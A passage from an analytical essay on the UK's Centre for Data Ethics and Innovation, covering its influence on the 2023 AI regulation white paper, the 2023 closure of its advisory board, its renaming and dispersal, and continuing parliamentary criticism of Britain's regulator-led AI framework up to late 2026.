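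BritainThinks used "accountability" to mean something closer to the white paper's principle of contestability and redress. Participants wanted a job applicant rejected by a supermarket to receive detailed, personal feedback and to be able to challenge the result, and they thought that contacting the company would be enough to do so. The government encouraged regulators to promote accessible ways to complain, including informal ones, and asked them to consider whether companies should have to justify decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. But the framework created no new rights or routes to redress, so whether the applicant got an explanation would depend on existing law and what the relevant regulator decided to do.

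The CDEI also ran a regular survey of attitudes to data and AI. In 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport cited its finding that 31% of respondents worried that the benefits would not reach everyone equally. The department used this figure to argue that unclear regulation might undermine trust, not to support a policy on inequality. The CDEI described its own influence in *The tide is changing* (2023), on a later round of the survey, writing that the findings would "continue to underpin" the government's approach.

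### Why existing regulators?

The CDEI favoured the regulator-led approach well before the government proposed it. In its bias review, it said that existing regulators should adapt their guidance and enforcement to algorithms, and that some would need new skills. It saw no need at that stage for a new specialist regulator or primary legislation on algorithmic bias. The government's position in 2022 was close to this, but it applied to AI risks in general rather than only to bias.

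The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport cited the December 2021 edition of the CDEI's *AI Barometer* as evidence that it was unclear how British law and regulators' powers applied to AI. It also cited a CDEI finding that 70% of surveyed businesses wanted more information to help them navigate legal requirements on data. Both citations helped make the case for clearer regulation, but they did not settle who should provide it, since a new AI regulator could also have promised clarity.

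The government named other sources for the design of its principles. Both papers build on the OECD's 2019 principles, which already included fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, and called for people to be able to challenge harmful outcomes. The government could therefore have arrived at all five of its principles without the CDEI. It also acknowledged the OECD's principles as a source more strongly than it did the CDEI's public research.

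The preference for light and flexible rules had several acknowledged precedents. In its Plan for Digital Regulation of July 2021, the government committed to regulating digital technology in a way that favoured innovation. The Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, which looked for ways to use Britain's regulatory freedom after Brexit, recommended in 2021 that rules be proportionate, experimental and focused on outcomes. In 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee, reported on how to put innovation-friendly regulation into practice. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, warned in March 2023 against regulating AI too early.

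In the white paper, the government mostly described its approach as "in line with" or "aligned with" these, which may mean only that they agreed. It did not claim to have derived its framework from all of them. Vallance's review appeared eight months after the 2022 policy paper, so it cannot have inspired the basic design. The review's clearest contribution was the proposed sandbox, which the white paper attributes to Vallance.

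The CDEI and these other bodies supported a similar system for different reasons. The CDEI thought that bias takes different forms in policing and lending, and that the people who know each field should set its standards. The Taskforce and the Plan for Digital Regulation focused more on avoiding rules that would hold back business. The government used both arguments, but it had accepted part of the CDEI's case before the centre began work. It already considered existing law an adequate foundation for dealing with AI when it founded the CDEI in 2018. The CDEI can therefore take some credit for providing evidence for the regulator-led approach, but the published record does not show that it originated the approach or the principles.

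## Judgements on the CDEI's record and the fate of its work

Critics objected more to the CDEI's position in government than to the quality of its work. They doubted that it was independent, that ministers listened to it and that public bodies used what it produced. The evidence is uneven, because some of the harshest comments came from anonymous insiders and some of the most favourable appeared on the CDEI's own blog.

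### Independence

In February 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, reported on the use of AI in public services. It saw no need for a new AI regulator, but wanted a body that would look for gaps in regulation and advise existing regulators about them. It endorsed the government's plan to give the CDEI this job, but urged ministers to clarify the centre's purpose quickly and then make it independent by law.

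Ministers dropped the plan for a statutory footing the following year. In September 2023 The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quoted a former senior CDEI official on the early expectation of independence: "the assumption was that was where we were headed". The official was anonymous, but the department had publicly promised the same thing in 2018.

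After 2021 the CDEI's best claim to independence was its advisory board. The board kept minutes, and although ministers chose its members, they did so through the standard public appointments process. One former member told The Record that the members' varied backgrounds had helped give the centre its independence. But the board never had a permanent chair. Edwina Dunn was interim chair at its second meeting, in January 2022, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was interim chair at its last.

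That last meeting took place on 5 September 2023, according to minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023). John Whittingdale, who had announced the centre's change of role two years earlier, attended part of it as a guest. The board closed on 9 September. The government did not publicly announce the closure and updated the board's web page without triggering an email to subscribers.

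The word "sacks" in The Record's headline is too strong. Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, told Parliament in October that the members' fixed terms had ended in September and that the CDEI would now draw on a broader pool of expertise. But the government could have renewed the board. In Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, a former member who had learned of the closure in August said there was "certainly an option for the board to continue". Lawrence said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand.

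The CDEI lost some independent scrutiny when its board closed, because a standing board can raise subjects that officials would rather avoid, whereas an expert brought in for one project usually answers the question officials have asked. The board had only ever been advisory, so its closure did not remove a check on ministers.

The timing also showed the government's interest in the most advanced AI systems. In early September 2023 it appointed advisers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had £100 million to study the dangers of these systems. The CDEI had started with £2.5 million for a year. One former board member told Computer Weekly that it was easier to focus on future "existential" risks than to examine how public bodies were already using AI, which "can raise tricky issues". Lawrence called the emphasis on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human or greater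 abilities, a "misleading framing" because it did not settle what to regulate now. The government did not accept that it had neglected the CDEI's field. DSIT said the wider pool of advisers would bring a diverse range of opinions, including those of former board members.

### Whether ministers took its advice

When the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) announced its new role in 2021, it wrote that much of its research, including its reviews of online targeting and algorithmic bias, was "directly informing government policy". It had access to the people who wrote the AI regulation policy. Nick Swanson, deputy head of the Office for AI, attended the CDEI's advisory board in January 2022, six months before the first policy paper appeared, according to the board's minutes.

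The former senior official was gloomier, telling The Record that by the time the centre had served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The official added that the Office for AI was also struggling to gain traction and that its white papers were "delayed and delayed and delayed". If this is right, the CDEI was trying to influence a policy unit that had little influence itself, and the quality of its advice may have mattered less than it should have.

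Some parliamentarians had wanted the CDEI to do more than advise. In December 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee, following up an earlier inquiry into AI, recommended that the centre establish and publish national standards for the ethical development and use of AI. That role would have put the CDEI at the centre of British AI policy. The government later gave the Office for AI the job of writing AI principles for the whole economy.

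The case for the CDEI rests on the practical work it did despite this. In the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), published 17 days after the board closed, Lawrence praised the staff for turning the views of academics, companies and civil society into workable policy. Marion Oswald, another departing board member, thought the centre had served as an expert "critical friend", perhaps uniquely within government, and had not been afraid of the "nitty-gritty". Oswald singled out its report on access to demographic data for detecting bias, a problem the government had left to regulators' judgement in the white paper.

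These tributes are weak evidence on their own, because people rarely criticise their hosts in a farewell post. The anonymous former member who criticised ministers in Computer Weekly had no obvious reason to flatter anyone, so their praise is more convincing. They said that the CDEI's staff had "always worked extremely professionally" and had taken account of the board's advice.

### Use of its tools

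Even the CDEI's supporters accepted that too few organisations used its tools. In the farewell post, Oswald wrote that the ATRS deserved to be "more widely known and adopted throughout the public sector". A former board member told The Record that central government had not adopted the standard extensively, and was "surprised and disappointed" that the government had not promoted it in the white paper, which it could have done at no cost.

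The government partly answered this criticism in 2024 by making the standard mandatory for central departments, though they were slow to comply. A requirement was probably necessary. Publishing a record invites questions about a department's algorithm, so the most cautious bodies have little reason to follow a voluntary standard.

The CDEI had reviewed the use of algorithms in policing and worked with forces directly. Yet a House of Lords inquiry concluded in March 2022 that police were deploying AI without thoroughly examining whether it worked or what its consequences were. Computer Weekly quoted the inquiry as saying that the people in charge were "making it up as they go along". The CDEI could not have prevented this by itself, since it had no power over police forces, but the finding shows how little published guidance can achieve when nobody has to follow it.

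The centre had more success in creating a market for AI assurance, although the quality of the services on sale remained uncertain. It also ran a prize challenge with the United States to encourage privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing the people it describes. When the board closed, the centre was designing another challenge, this one on reducing bias in real AI systems.

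### The renaming and the split

The government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on 6 February 2024, the day it responded to the white paper consultation. *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) explained that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" of helping organisations to adopt AI responsibly. The new name dropped the word "ethics", and the government now described the former centre as a directorate, an ordinary division of a department.

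In October 2025 Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) that the rebranding had not changed the centre's remit, although its functions had evolved since 2018. This answer is reasonable, if limited, because the centre's role had changed most in 2021, and the new name came later and reflected that change.

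The unit kept that name for less than a year. In January 2025 DSIT divided the unit's staff and work among three teams, as announced in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Eighteen months later a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out the new arrangement on 22 July.

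| The unit's work | Where it went in January 2025 | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible use of AI in the public sector, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies | Government Digital Service | The Government Digital Service moved to DCMS; public sector AI adoption moved to the Cabinet Office |
| AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, a competition for AI innovations | AI Opportunities Unit | AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, but the home of the assurance work was unconfirmed |
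| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team | Digital inclusion moved to DCMS |

The unit defended the 2025 split by saying that specialists would now sit close to the work they were meant to improve. An official who writes guidance on algorithms may well have more effect in the team that builds government services than in a separate centre. The Government Digital Service also planned a panel of outside advisers on responsible AI, which might replace some of what the CDEI's board had offered. But the CDEI had been able to compare bias in policing with bias in lending and consider both alongside public opinion, and after the split no single team had that task.

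It is also hard to tell how much of the work survived. Murray told Parliament in a separate answer on staffing (2025) that the unit had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of March 2024. He gave no figure for the CDEI a year earlier, because it had then belonged to DCMS. Asked how many people now did equivalent work in the Government Digital Service, he replied that there was "no direct equivalence" between its functions and the unit's. A day earlier, in *Innovation* (2025), he had listed three areas of the unit's work that had joined that service. The two answers may be compatible if the service had reorganised the work, but Parliament cannot tell from them whether the government was putting more or less effort into it.

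The 2026 reorganisation added to the uncertainty. If the transparency team stayed with the Government Digital Service, it is back in the department where the CDEI began, while the officials who promote AI across the civil service work for the Cabinet Office. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Heloise Dunlop objected to this kind of separation. DSIT could consider AI together with the government's wider digital strategy. The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service. Dunlop conceded that DSIT had struggled at first to influence the rest of government, but thought ministers should have backed it more instead of starting again.

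Two weeks after the announcement, Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported that Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, was still asking ministers to confirm which teams had gone where. That summer, Claire Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, which leads the AI assurance consortium, wrote that BCS did not know which department would be responsible for the consortium.

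Some now want the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, to take over part of the CDEI's old role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) proposed in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it anchor the British assurance industry. It could maintain shared testing software and help define what public buyers should demand from assurance firms, which UKAS could then certify. They admitted that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit, but argued that no other public body was better placed.

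The institute is far better funded and better known than the CDEI was, but it has a similar weakness in that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and restoring access took 17 days.

### Criticism of the framework

The white paper's critics mostly worried about uses of AI that fall between or outside the remits of existing regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, warned in 2023 that the plan would leave the technology "only partially regulated", Computer Weekly reported. The institute added that the government's data protection reforms would weaken already limited safeguards.

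Huw Roberts and colleagues were more sympathetic to the basic design in *Internet Policy Review* in 2023. They thought that regulators who knew their sectors could write rules suited to each context, much as the CDEI had argued about bias. But they objected that central government was increasingly trying to promote innovation by weakening checks. They also pointed to tensions between Westminster and the devolved nations, and to the influence of EU decisions. They warned that without changes, Britain might become a reluctant follower in AI governance instead of a leader.

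Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, argued that the white paper was particularly unsuitable for the public sector. A bank has a financial regulator, but many public services have no equivalent with authority over the technology they use. If a council buys an AI system to rank families on a housing list, the Information Commissioner's Office can examine how it handles personal data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can consider discrimination, but neither is responsible for deciding whether the system ranks families sensibly. Sanchez-Graells thought it a mistake to expect public buyers to fill such gaps through their contracts, and wanted an independent authority to oversee public sector AI. His criticism is especially relevant to the CDEI's legacy because the centre had proposed stronger duties for public bodies than for companies, and the white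 paper contained no such duties.

DSIT replied to these and other criticisms in February 2024. It kept the five principles and the regulator-led approach, offered regulators £10 million to improve their expertise, and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It declined to introduce the promised duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, preferring to see first how the voluntary scheme worked. But it accepted that the developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems would eventually need binding rules. In May the Commons science committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient.

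By 2026 the complaints had hardly changed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, held ten oral evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, called the law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee objected that powerful developers could pass liability to the businesses that used their systems. An employer might then be liable for discrimination by recruitment software it could not inspect. The committee wanted an AI bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a new regulator.

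It also found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". In 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life had wanted the CDEI to have a role close to that of co-ordinator. The white paper's central functions were supposed to meet the same need from within government.

Supporters of better coordination disagree about whether to create a new regulator. Announcing the committee's 2026 report, its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator that would set policy and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". Regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 preferred a coordinating body, according to Computer Weekly. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes proposed something similar in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*. His private member's bill would create a statutory AI Authority to coordinate regulators and identify gaps.

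A coordinator could settle which regulator should act on a biased recruitment tool without duplicating regulators' existing expertise, but it could not help much if none of them had the power to act. Since the white paper, Parliament has strengthened at least one regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which will be able to compel technical audits under the Data (Use and Access) Act. But no comparable power covers AI as a whole.

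### The duty on regulators and the missing AI bill

The government never enacted the duty on regulators. The Labour government elected in July 2024 instead promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by autumn 2025 it had not begun to consult on a bill. A witness told Parliament's human rights committee that ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". On that description, it would have done little about the uses of AI that the CDEI had worked on.

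In June 2026 Parliament debated a private member's bill on AI regulation. One speaker wanted a cross-sector law based on principles and attacked the existing approach as "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal" (Westminster Brief, *AI Regulation Bill*). Narayan (2026) said in a September letter to a Commons committee chair that the government was still examining how the existing framework needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

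The government answered the human rights committee on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He will seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) listed the Compact's aims as human control of AI, beneficial use, openness about risks and independent checks on developers.

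Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But in early December 2026 there was still no timetable for an AI bill, and businesses that used AI remained subject to the same kinds of law as in 2023: data protection, equality, consumer protection and the rules of their own sectors.
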